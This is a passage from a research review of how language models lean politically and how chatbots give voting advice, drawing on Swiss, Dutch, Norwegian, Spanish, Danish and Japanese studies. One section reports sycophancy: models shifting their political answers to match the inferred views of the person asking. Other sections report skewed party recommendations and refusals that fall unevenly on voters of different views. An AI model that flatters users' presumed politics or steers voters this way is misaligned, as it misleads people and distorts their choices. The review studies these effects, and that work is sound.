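Barmettler tested nine leading models of early 2026 on 48 Swiss national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Each model received a short summary from the official voters' booklet and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models. Parties publish a recommendation before each vote, so agreement is the share of a party's yes or no recommendations that the model matched.

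From left to right, the six parties are the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals (GLP), Die Mitte (Christian democratic), the FDP (liberal) and the SVP (national conservative). For each model, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between a party's place in this order and its agreement with the model. If d is the difference between a party's two ranks, the correlation for six parties is

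ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35

A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls steadily from the SP to the SVP. The average correlation for the eight models was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. It was higher on the referendums for every model, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008).

The correlation can be positive even when a model agrees most with a centre party, so the positive figure doesn't mean that the models became right-wing. For example, a model that agreed most with Die Mitte, followed by the FDP, the GLP, the SP, the Greens and the SVP, would have a correlation of 0.03. Moving the SVP up to fourth place would raise it to 0.54. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte. Compared with the questionnaire, average agreement fell by 37 percentage points for the SP and 33 for the Greens, but only 6 for the FDP.

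The definition of the centre used here includes the SP, Die Mitte and the FDP. The models therefore moved rightwards within the centre, as well as away from the Greens. The questionnaire result was also less left-wing than the correlation suggests. On a map that Barmettler drew from the members' answers, the models' average position was closest to the GLP and Die Mitte.

### Possible reasons for the shift to the middle

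Two of the eight models rejected nearly everything.

| Model | Yes votes, in German | Votes with the same answer in all four national languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 50% |

Grok voted against 91% of the proposals for progressive change and 94% of those for conservative change. Mistral rejected 78% and 88% of them, respectively. Barmettler reasonably calls this an aversion to change rather than an ideology. It reduces a model's agreement most with the left, whose parties recommended change more often. But the other six models voted yes about as often as no, and at least three of them also agreed most with Die Mitte, so an aversion to change can't fully explain that agreement.

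The models may also have memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 47 of the 48 referendums. If Die Mitte is usually on the winning side, a model that repeats past results will also appear to agree with Die Mitte. Barmettler argues that memory could not have caused the shift, because memorising a result does not determine which party's recommendation a vote matches, but this argument overlooks how often the results may match Die Mitte's recommendations.

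Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but two of the models in this check had only eight such votes each. DeepSeek's answers are better evidence that the models were not recalling results from memory, because they matched Die Mitte's recommendations 88% of the time but the popular result only 70% of the time.

However, DeepSeek also matched the government's recommendation on 89% of the votes. It may have followed the government rather than the centre, and this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The booklets are official texts, and even a summary without arguments could favour the government's position.

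The change of answer scale is a smaller problem. A yes-or-no answer scores either 100 or 0 against a recommendation, while the questionnaire gives partial credit, so the drops of 37 and 6 points do not reliably measure how far the models moved. But the scale is a poor explanation for the change in direction. The questionnaire's formula slightly favours parties whose members give moderate answers, which should have helped Die Mitte, yet Die Mitte did not come first on the questionnaire.

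Barmettler prefers the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a specific law has drawbacks. The two tests differ less sharply than this suggests. One Smartvote question, on a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, is quite specific, and the Smartvote prompts included counterarguments that the referendum summaries lacked. A cleaner test would present the same proposals to the models in both formats, using votes held after the models' training data end. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for the shift is one author's study of eight models in one country, though the data and code are public.

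### Thousands of parliamentary motions

Chen and colleagues used far more proposals but smaller and older models. They collected 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024, 10,584 Norwegian ones from 2018 to 2024, and 2,480 Spanish ones from 2016 to 2025. They instructed the models only to vote for or against each motion, or to abstain in the Spanish case. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one specialised model each for Norwegian and Spanish.

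| Country | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | PVV and Forum for Democracy (far right) |
| Norway | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives and Progress Party |
| Spain | Left-wing parties | People's Party and Vox |

Norway's Labour Party, the main social democratic party, came in between. The general order was the same for the Norwegian and Spanish specialist models. Chen and colleagues also varied the voting prompt on the Dutch and Norwegian motions, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose", and the general order stayed the same. Small models changed some individual votes under the new wording, but the two GPT models rarely did.

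The researchers also placed models and parties on a common map. They used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economic and social issues, and fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes. They then applied the regression to the models' votes.

On this map, the models look more centrist than the agreement scores suggest. In the Netherlands, they are near the middle of the economic scale. On social issues, they are close to the Christian democratic CDA and far from GreenLeft–Labour, although they agree with GreenLeft–Labour on many motions. The method may partly explain this, because a regression tends to place a model near the average of all parties when its votes don't closely follow any one party. The agreement scores are easier to interpret, but they depend on which motions a parliament votes on.

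### Who tables the motions, and who votes for them

Suppose that the invented party Harbour governs, with Meadow and Hill in opposition. Their parliament votes on 100 motions, most of them from Meadow.

| Party | Motions tabled | Motions supported | Agreement with a model that always votes for | Agreement with a model that always votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 60 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
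| Hill | 20 | 45 | 45% | 55% |
| Harbour | 20 | 40 | 40% | 60% |

Neither model's votes depend on what the motions propose, yet one model appears to side with Meadow and the other with the government. For the same reason, the share of motions that pass affects where a model appears to stand politically. If the governing majority defeats most motions, a model inclined to vote yes will look like an opponent of the government. In the European Parliament, where most proposals pass, the same inclination makes a model look centrist, which may have happened with the default assistants that Kreutner and colleagues tested.

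If left-wing opposition parties tabled most of the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions, a tendency to vote yes could explain much of the models' apparent agreement with the left. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the motions passed or how often each model voted yes. They did record who tabled the Dutch and Norwegian motions, so they could compare the models' agreement on motions from the left with their agreement on motions from the right.

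Norway's change of government in October 2021 provides another check. Labour was in opposition before the change, and the Conservatives were afterwards. If the models agreed more with Labour than with the Conservatives in both periods, opposition status could not explain the difference.

Some of the existing results are evidence against the idea that the models simply tend to say yes. The two Dutch far-right parties were in opposition for most of the period, yet the models agreed with them least. Being in opposition is therefore not enough to produce high agreement, and the content of the motions probably matters too.

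The Swiss result could also differ from that of Chen and colleagues for reasons unrelated to who proposes what. Chen and colleagues gave the models only a request for action, usually without saying what it would cost, whereas the Swiss summaries describe a law. Barmettler suggests that costs make models cautious, which would explain why their answers to the motions resemble their answers to a questionnaire. But the two studies also used different generations of models, and nobody appears to have given the same models both tasks.

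### The same motion under another party's name

Chen and colleagues then repeated the votes with a party's name in the instruction, attributing every motion to every party in turn. If R is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against, the bias for a party is

100% × average of (R with the party named − R with no party named)

If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when the prompt names no party and 540 when it attributes them to Hill, its bias for Hill is −6%. The motions are the same in both cases, so the number each party actually tabled cannot affect the comparison.

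Naming a party reduced support most consistently when the party was right-wing. Llama 3 and the two GPT models showed this clearly, and GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries. The effect extended beyond the far right to the liberal VVD in the Netherlands, the Conservatives in Norway and the People's Party in Spain, which all count as centre parties here. The models' reactions to party names therefore do not favour the centre as a whole.

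Increases in support were smaller and less systematic. Dutch left and centre-left parties gained somewhat when their names were attached, especially with Llama 2, but that model also became more favourable to the agrarian populist BBB and to every Spanish party. Mistral became less favourable to almost every Norwegian party. Mentioning any party can change a model's votes, so differences between parties are better evidence of bias than the change from the version with no name.

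A party's name can also carry relevant information. A motion to "review asylum procedures" probably means something different coming from Vox than from the Spanish social democrats, so a person might vote differently depending on who proposed it. Repeating the test with only the most specific motions would show how much of the effect comes from using the name to interpret vague wording and how much comes from the name itself.

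### Why larger models look further left

Larger models leaned further left in a test using the German Wahl-O-Mat. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave its 38 statements for the 2025 federal election to versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek R1 and S1. They calculated each model's agreement with the five main parties, allocated imaginary Bundestag seats on that basis, and averaged the parties' positions on a scale from −100% (left) to +100% (right). Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were on average 9% to the left of centre, compared with 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest.

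The sample is small, and the largest models were all versions of Llama, so size is not the only difference between the groups. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues found the same pattern within two model families and offer a good explanation for it. They used the Political Compass test, which scores random answers as zero when the order of the options is balanced, so a small model that barely responds to the statements looks like a moderate.

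The answers to individual statements support this explanation. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters chose the left-leaning side of economic statements 50% of the time, as random answers would, so its result is not evidence of centrist views. The left-leaning share rose with each larger version and reached 71% for the one with 27 billion parameters.

When asked to be centrist, the 27-billion-parameter version kept much the same political leaning but expressed it more mildly. Its share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but it still chose the left-leaning side 64% of the time.

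### Changing the wording, the language or the person asking

Many researchers object that such questionnaires measure the wording as much as the model. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 points to the right on the economic scale of the Political Compass when the language changed, but the shift disappeared when the statements were paraphrased. Answer habits can also look like a political position. According to Debevc and colleagues, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.4 points towards the authoritarian end of the test's social scale, which runs from −10 to +10.

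The language of the questions can affect a model's agreement with all parties at once. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat to three chatbots in German and English. GPT-3.5 matched the Greens on 58% of the statements in English and 84% in German, but its agreement with the far-right AfD also rose, from 11% to 26%. The parties' ranking stayed much the same. In the Swiss referendums, Llama voted yes 65% of the time in German and 94% in Italian, so for some models changing the language matters more than most differences between parties.

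The person asking can matter even more. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions from American surveys. All six leaned left by default. The researchers then took 500 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans and added one sentence about who was asking.

| Person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across models) |
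|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70% to 77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

Introducing the questioner as an academic researcher changed each model's result by no more than 5 percentage points. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models what answer an unspecified person wanted to hear, the models chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time. The researchers conclude that a standard test partly measures how a model adapts its answers to a questioner it treats as a liberal academic.

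The results show convincingly that a model's position depends on its audience, but they are weaker evidence about why it leans left by default, because a model's account of what someone wants to hear may not reflect what causes its answers. Models also shift much more for the conservative partly because their answers already match the Democrats' side on three-quarters of the questions, which leaves little room to move further left.

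The default leaning also appears outside multiple-choice questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed eight models in multi-stage role-play scenarios, and seven scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, but its scores varied too much to distinguish that average from zero.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used posts by real politicians in 23 countries. They asked models to react to each post in seven ways and discarded posts on which a model's reactions conflicted. Most models supported posts from Ukrainian parties and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. These are clear positions that a left–right score would not capture.

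### What instruction tuning changes

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared base models with their tuned versions. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. Each statement appeared in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning, and each of these with ten different introductions. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement. Their overall score is

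(net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores zero, because its net agreement is 1 for both left and right. This safeguard is useful because GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse work should not expect support and that the government should do more to provide for everyone.

The base models scored close to zero on average, and tuning moved the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models to the left. None of the tuned models was clearly right-wing. But these averages can hide large contradictions. The base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model looked moderately left-wing with one introduction and strongly right-wing with another. Faulborn and colleagues also had to discard many of the base models' replies.

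Tuning also changes how often a model answers yes. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered no to all 1,222 questions. Tuning the smaller Llama base model into an assistant reduced its share of yes answers from 65% to 46%, and the larger model's share fell from 70% to 53%. On a questionnaire with more left-wing than right-wing statements, changes of this size could look like a political shift even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

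Ceron and colleagues took more care with unstable answers, collecting 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting advice tools while varying the wording and the instructions. Their finding that base models lean the same way as tuned ones, but more weakly, is therefore less likely to result from a particular choice of wording.

It is also compatible with the near-zero scores that Faulborn and colleagues found, because a weak leaning in erratic answers can average out to almost nothing. Tuning could make such a leaning visible by teaching the model to answer consistently, just as a larger model shows a leaning that a smaller one cannot express. Tuning could also add political content, since OLMo 3's tuning data are more left-leaning than its pretraining data.

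The evidence supports a leftward shift in the positions models state after tuning, but it doesn't establish how much of that shift is new. It also doesn't conflict with Lerner and Yvon's finding that tuning barely changed which parties' speeches a model predicts best, because a model can learn to state a position more firmly without getting better at predicting the party that holds it. Retuning the same base model on data with the political content removed would help separate the effects of pretraining and tuning. If the retuned model still leaned left, the lean probably came from pretraining.

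## Voting advice from chatbots

To give good voting advice, a chatbot needs accurate information about the positions of every party on the ballot, and it has to compare them with the voter's views and identify the closest match. Tests of imitation or default positions cover only parts of this task. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and a Dutch regulator tested the whole task around elections in three countries. In the Netherlands, the chatbots steered voters away from most of the centre parties, the opposite of a pull towards the centre.

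### The Dutch regulator's test

The Netherlands held an early parliamentary election on 29 October 2025. About a week earlier, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French developer Mistral. The authority compared the chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting aids similar to Germany's Wahl-O-Mat.

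The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes the design in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). The regulator used statements from the two voting aids to create fictitious voters whose views matched those of particular parties. It asked the chatbots for the three most suitable parties for each voter, then checked whether the advice fitted the party behind the profile. The test therefore had a right answer, unlike tests of a model's default positions.

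News reports disagree about the number of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500, while *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives 200 per party. Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) says 15 parties held seats at the time, so 200 profiles for each would total 3,000.

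In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). Some parties almost never came first, even when the profile matched their views exactly. The table compares the advice with the seats that eight of the parties won in the elections before and after the test. The two percentages come from Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

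| Party | Politics | Seats won in 2023 (of 150) | Seats won in 2025 (of 150) | First choice in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVV | Far right | 37 | 26 | 30% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | Green and social democratic | 25 | 20 | 25% |
| VVD | Liberal, centre-right | 24 | 22 | Much less often |
| D66 | Liberal | 9 | 26 | Much less often |
| SP | Socialist | 5 | 3 | Much less often |
| BBB | Agrarian populist | 7 | 4 | Almost never |
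| CDA | Christian democratic | 5 | 18 | Almost never |
| JA21 | Conservative right | 1 | 9 | Surprisingly often |

If the regulator used the same number of profiles for each of the 15 parties, a perfect adviser would name each party first for one profile in 15, or 6.7%. The chatbots named the PVV for 30%. Even if they recognised every PVV profile, at most

6.7 / 30 ≈ 22%

of their PVV recommendations could have been right. The same calculation gives at most 27% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Together, at least 42% of all first choices must have gone to one of these two parties by mistake. Some of the mistakes may be minor, since a voter whose closest match is the Party for the Animals may also agree with GroenLinks-PvdA on most things.

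The chatbots would probably make fewer mistakes with real voters, because real voters do not divide evenly among 15 parties. But the two parties' share of the advice was also well above their share of seats, which was 41% in 2023 and 31% in 2025.

The chatbots omitted the CDA even though it was one of the main contenders to provide the next prime minister. Just before the election, the Jakarta Post (2025) reported that the PVV was in the lead, with GroenLinks-PvdA and the CDA closing in. All the major parties had ruled out an alliance with the PVV, so the prime minister was likely to come from the runner-up. The chatbots also rarely put D66 first, though it won the election with 16.9% of the vote, just ahead of the PVV on 16.8%, according to International IDEA's *Netherlands Parliamentary Elections, 29 October 2025*.

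GroenLinks-PvdA is hard to classify because it combines Labour, which counts as a centre party by this definition, with the Greens, which do not. The VVD, D66 and the CDA all count as centre parties, but the chatbots seldom recommended any of them.

### One party for each side

The chatbots matched most left-wing progressive profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative ones with the PVV, a pattern the regulator calls a "vacuum cleaner effect". Joost van der Burgt, the regulator's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick the party that seems a safe choice for one end of the spectrum and can fail to distinguish parties with similar views.

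Prominence is another possible explanation, but it doesn't fit the results on its own. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had won the most seats in 2023, and models have more information about parties that people write about often. But the VVD had won only one seat fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA, and a VVD prime minister had led the country from 2010 to 2024, so the training data must contain a great deal about the party. JA21 had a single seat and comparatively little press coverage, yet the chatbots recommended it surprisingly often.

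The models' own political leanings explain the results even less well. When Chen and colleagues had models vote on Dutch motions without assigning them a persona, the models agreed least with the PVV and another far-right party. A chatbot that based its advice on its default positions would therefore be unlikely to recommend the PVV most often.

The best explanation combines van der Burgt's with the parties' prominence. A chatbot seems to judge which side a voter is on, then name a party it strongly associates with that side. Chatbots name the VVD and the CDA less often because the PVV is a more typical answer for "right-wing", and neither is a typical answer for "left-wing". This also fits Batzner and colleagues' finding that models were particularly inaccurate about the positions of centrist German parties. But it is an interpretation of the results, and JA21's frequent appearance shows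 that chatbots did not name the same party for every right-wing profile.

In a Danish study, the models recommended a different mixture of parties. Researchers led by Stephanie Brandl tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026, around the time of Denmark's general election. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), they built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a voting aid and asked the models to recommend parties. They supplied no background material, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

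The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Venstre, a liberal party, was in government at the time and had led many earlier governments, so a lack of text about it is unlikely to explain this result.

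The Danish results don't show a consistent advantage for the centre or for its opponents. The Moderates gained, while Venstre and the Conservatives, which also count as centre parties here, lost. As in the Dutch results, the models recommended a few parties to voters of neighbouring parties. Their advice again differed from their default positions. When the models answered the voting aid's statements themselves, their answers were close to the positions of the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, but neither was among the three parties they recommended too often.

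### Japan's 2026 election

The most detailed experiment concerns Japan's snap lower-house election of 8 February 2026. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models which of eleven parties a voter should choose on the proportional ballot, where people vote for a party instead of a candidate. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched the web and one that searched both the web and posts on X.

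Each prompt, written in Japanese, gave the voter's gender, region and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Most prompts also named the voter's most important issue and stated a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on it. With 12 issues and a control condition that stated no opinion, the number of profiles was

2 genders × 2 types of area × 11 regions × 25 conditions = 1,100

Miyazaki and Hall put all 1,100 to the models each day for the last week of the campaign. Because of technical errors, GPT-4o Mini has results for only five of the seven days, which leaves 36,300 observations across all the models.

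In the control condition, the models had no uniform left-wing bias. GPT-4o Mini and the two versions of Grok recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), a mainstream conservative party, in 41% to 50% of answers. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to name any party more than half the time. The models recommended the Japanese Communist Party in 0% to 7% of answers, depending on the model.

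A single left-leaning opinion could change this completely. The table shows how many percentage points each opinion added to the Communists' share, compared with the control condition.

| Opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok (web only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations to politicians | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution unchanged | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
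| Spend on welfare instead of more defence | +58 | +66 | +70 | +74 |
| Replace nuclear power with renewables | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 |
| Build cooperative relations with China | +1 | +60 | +42 | 0 |
| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 |
| Abolish the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 |

The last two rows show that the effect depends on the issue. On food tax, six of the eleven parties wanted to cut the tax permanently or abolish it, so the opinion was not specific to the Communists. On foreign workers, GPT-5 Mini instead moved 72 points towards the LDP. By comparison, the voter's gender changed the LDP's share by at most 7 points in any model.

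Miyazaki and Hall compared the stated opinions with the parties' manifestos and their answers to a questionnaire from the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*. Wherever the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party shared it, usually the Social Democratic Party and often the left-wing Reiwa Shinsengumi.

The clearest case of bad advice concerned China. The Communists answered "neither" when asked about strengthening relations with China, as did the LDP, while the Social Democrats and the right-leaning Innovation party agreed outright. But GPT-5 Mini and Gemini were far more likely to recommend the Communist Party to a voter who wanted cooperation with China. These models seem to have matched the opinion to the party's reputation, much as simulated ID members of the European Parliament opposed laws that the real members supported.

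Right-leaning opinions had less uniform effects. Support for amending the constitution added 50 to 68 points to the LDP's share. But when the voter wanted fewer seats in parliament, which the study also classed as a right-leaning opinion, four of the five models almost entirely stopped recommending the LDP. The models therefore did not direct all right-leaning voters in Japan to a single party, whereas in the Dutch test they directed nearly all of them to the PVV.

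The design somewhat exaggerates how concentrated the advice is on one party, because a single stated opinion gives the chatbot little information and the prompt asks for exactly one party. As with simulated voters, a model that always names the most typical party leaves out the others that fit, and Grok's answers look like this. A voter who described views on ten issues might get more varied advice, though the Dutch profiles were based on full sets of statements and the chatbots still favoured two parties.

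Newer parties also did badly in the models' recommendations in Japan. Sanseito, founded in 2020, and Team Mirai, founded in 2025, performed well in the election, but the models rarely recommended them in the control condition. The Centrist Reform Coalition was the largest party to the left of the LDP, but two established parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito, had formed it only a few weeks earlier, in January 2026. Web search was on, so the models could have found information about all three.

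### Did the Communist Party's website cause the effect?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the effect to the sources that models can access. The Communist Party's website, including its newspaper *Shimbun Akahata*, is fully open, while many large Japanese newspapers try to block AI companies' software. A chatbot searching for election news might therefore find the party's account more easily than independent reporting.

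The models' citations give this some support. Party websites, mostly the Communists', were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers. Miyazaki and Hall also tested whether models could tell journalism from party publicity. They gave four models the addresses of 30 web pages, 100 times each, with and without search. The models recognised newspapers and broadcasters almost every time, but some also labelled certain party pages as news in most trials, and search did not reliably help.

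*Akahata* is hard to classify. It has a masthead, signed editorials and news-style articles, so calling it a newspaper isn't entirely wrong. But a chatbot may mislead voters by treating its claims as those of a neutral observer.

However, neither result shows that the website caused the recommendations. A model that would have recommended the Communists anyway may cite their website in support, which would produce the same citations. The differences between models also count against this explanation. The web-only version of Grok drew mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, more than any other model, yet the two versions of Grok had some of the largest shifts towards the Communists. Grok's citations also show that the newspapers' barriers did not block every AI search service.

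On 11 March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall ran a better test by giving the 1,100 profiles to four of the models again, with and without search. Without search, all four still recommended the Communists more often to left-leaning voters. The effect was as large as before, or slightly larger, in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

A follow-up on 17 March used four of the strongest models then available, with 100 profiles each. These are the average effects of a left-leaning opinion on the Communists' share, in percentage points:

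| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 | +60 |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 | +42 |

Search made little difference to the three models in the table. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also favoured the Communists when it could search, but without search it refused to answer 96 of the 100 prompts. The estimates are rough because only four of each model's 100 profiles stated no opinion. Grok 4.20 may also have learned the election result in training.

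These runs don't support the explanation in Miyazaki and Hall's abstract. Training alone is enough to produce the effect in most of the models, and search at most strengthens it in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's supplement comes close to this conclusion when it describes the link between left-leaning opinions and the Communists as a "structural feature of these models".

Letting Grok search X as well as the web also changed little. The largest change for any party was a gain of 1.9 points for Reiwa Shinsengumi, and the Communists lost 1.0 point. These changes are far smaller than the effect of stating an opinion. Miyazaki and Hall interpret the overall change as a modest shift to the left, contrary to the expectation that posts on X would push a model to the right.

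The open website could still have contributed through training, because developers' crawlers could copy decades of party material from it. Newspapers' recent efforts to block AI are a less likely cause, at least for GPT-4o Mini, because its training data end in October 2023, two months after OpenAI announced a way for websites to refuse its training crawler. Paywalls are much older and may have mattered more.

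Alternatively, Japanese writers of all kinds may mention the Communists more often than any other party in connection with pacifism and opposition to corporate donations. Counting such mentions in an open training corpus would help decide between these explanations. To measure the effect of search itself, researchers could leave it on but remove the Communist Party's website from the results.

### Refusals

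The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants developers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Van der Burgt compares requests for such advice with requests for help making weapons, which chatbots already decline. Developers had told the regulator or the public that they were taking measures to prevent voting advice, but the regulator found that these often did not work.

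In the Japanese experiment, GPT-5 Mini refused 20.2% of requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.8% and GPT-4o Mini 0.5%, while neither version of Grok refused any. Most of Gemini's refusals came when the voter had stated no opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 without search similarly refused all four prompts that stated no opinion and answered all the others.

The models recommend no party to someone who states no views, but they confidently recommend one to someone who mentions the constitution, even though several parties fit. This is an odd distinction if the aim is to avoid influencing votes. The models may treat a request that includes an opinion as a matching task, and a request without one as a question about their own preference.

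Models that refuse only some requests for voting advice can also do so unevenly. GPT-5 Mini refused 21.1% of voters with right-leaning opinions and 16.4% of those with left-leaning ones. The rate reached 38% for voters who opposed accepting more foreign workers. The gap probably reflects caution about immigration more than about the right in general, but it still means that voters with some views get less help than others, which would not happen if the model declined every such request.

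Search can change whether a model answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every Japanese prompt without search, but with search it recommended parties to most voters who stated an opinion.

### Local parties, and parties that were not standing

National parties are easier for chatbots to recommend than local ones, because even the smaller national parties appear in the national press. In March 2026, the Dutch regulator published a second test, this time for municipal elections, where parties that exist in only one town often win a large share of the vote. According to the technology company Beeble, the test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, and less than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. NL Times also ran a headline on 12 March saying that the chatbots ignored local parties.

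This result fits the evidence on recall much better than it fits a bias towards the left, right or centre, because a party that contests a single town council may appear only in a few local news stories and on its own website. Search could fill the gap, but only if the chatbot looks up the parties on that town's ballot before it answers. The omission affects parties across the political spectrum, so a test that scores advice only from left to right would not detect it.

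Some specialised tools made more obvious mistakes. Before the same elections, local media in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen reported on voting aids that their makers had generated with AI. According to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, the reports described tools that showed parties that did not exist and asked about subjects outside a municipal council's powers. Most of the coverage concerned keus.nl, whose maker took it offline and called it an interesting experiment that still had too many defects.

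Keus.nl used Anthropic's Claude. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house, the minister attributed the errors to language models predicting likely text instead of using expert-checked information about the election. The minister argued that this makes their answers unreliable even under very strict instructions. That is fair for a model relying only on its training, but too sweeping for a tool that first loads the official list of candidates, since software can check every party's name against the list before showing it.

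### How many voters ask, and whether they follow the advice

A minority of voters say they would use AI for voting advice, and young people are more willing to do so than older people. The University of Amsterdam (2025) published answers from the LISS panel, a Dutch survey, shortly before the 2025 election.

| Age | Likely to ask AI for voting advice | Might ask | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
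| 35 to 54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, puts the overall share at one in ten. These figures measure intentions, and some people who thought they might ask will not have done so. Slightly fewer people use chatbots for news, with 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 and 5% of the whole population doing so, according to figures cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

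British figures are similar. *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for* (Barron, 2026) reports a poll by the communications consultancy MHP in which 13% of the public said they talk to chatbots to form their political opinions. In the same poll, 23% believed that AI gives a more accurate picture of political issues than the BBC, which suggests that some users would not check the advice elsewhere. Forming an opinion is broader than asking for a party to vote for, so the British and Dutch figures are not directly comparable.

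Much less is known about whether the advice changes votes. The Dutch, Danish and Japanese tests used fictitious voters, so they measure only what chatbots recommend. Miyazaki and Hall cite conflicting research on the effect. Fisher and colleagues concluded in 2024 that biased AI can influence political decisions, but a 2025 experiment by Velez, Green and Sevi is titled *Chatbot Voting Advice Applications inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters*. Young people without a party should be among the easiest to persuade, so a weak effect on them is a reason to doubt that chatbots sway large numbers of committed voters.

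Advice can also be useful without changing anyone's vote. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien about a study in which people used a chatbot to explain the terms in a voting aid. Participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using it and to feel better informed afterwards. Zhu still advises voters to ask chatbots for information about the parties, not for a recommendation.

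Even a small effect could matter in a close election. Suppose that 10% of voters ask a chatbot and one in ten of them follows its advice. Suppose also that the chatbot recommends the PVV to 30% of these followers, of whom 17% would have voted for it anyway. The party's share of the national vote would rise by

0.10 × 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.17) = 0.0013

or 0.13 percentage points. The rate at which people follow the advice is invented, and real users would not receive the same mix of recommendations as the regulator's profiles. A survey would struggle to detect a change of that size, but D66 finished ahead of the PVV by only a fraction of a percentage point.

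## What narrows the gaps between parties

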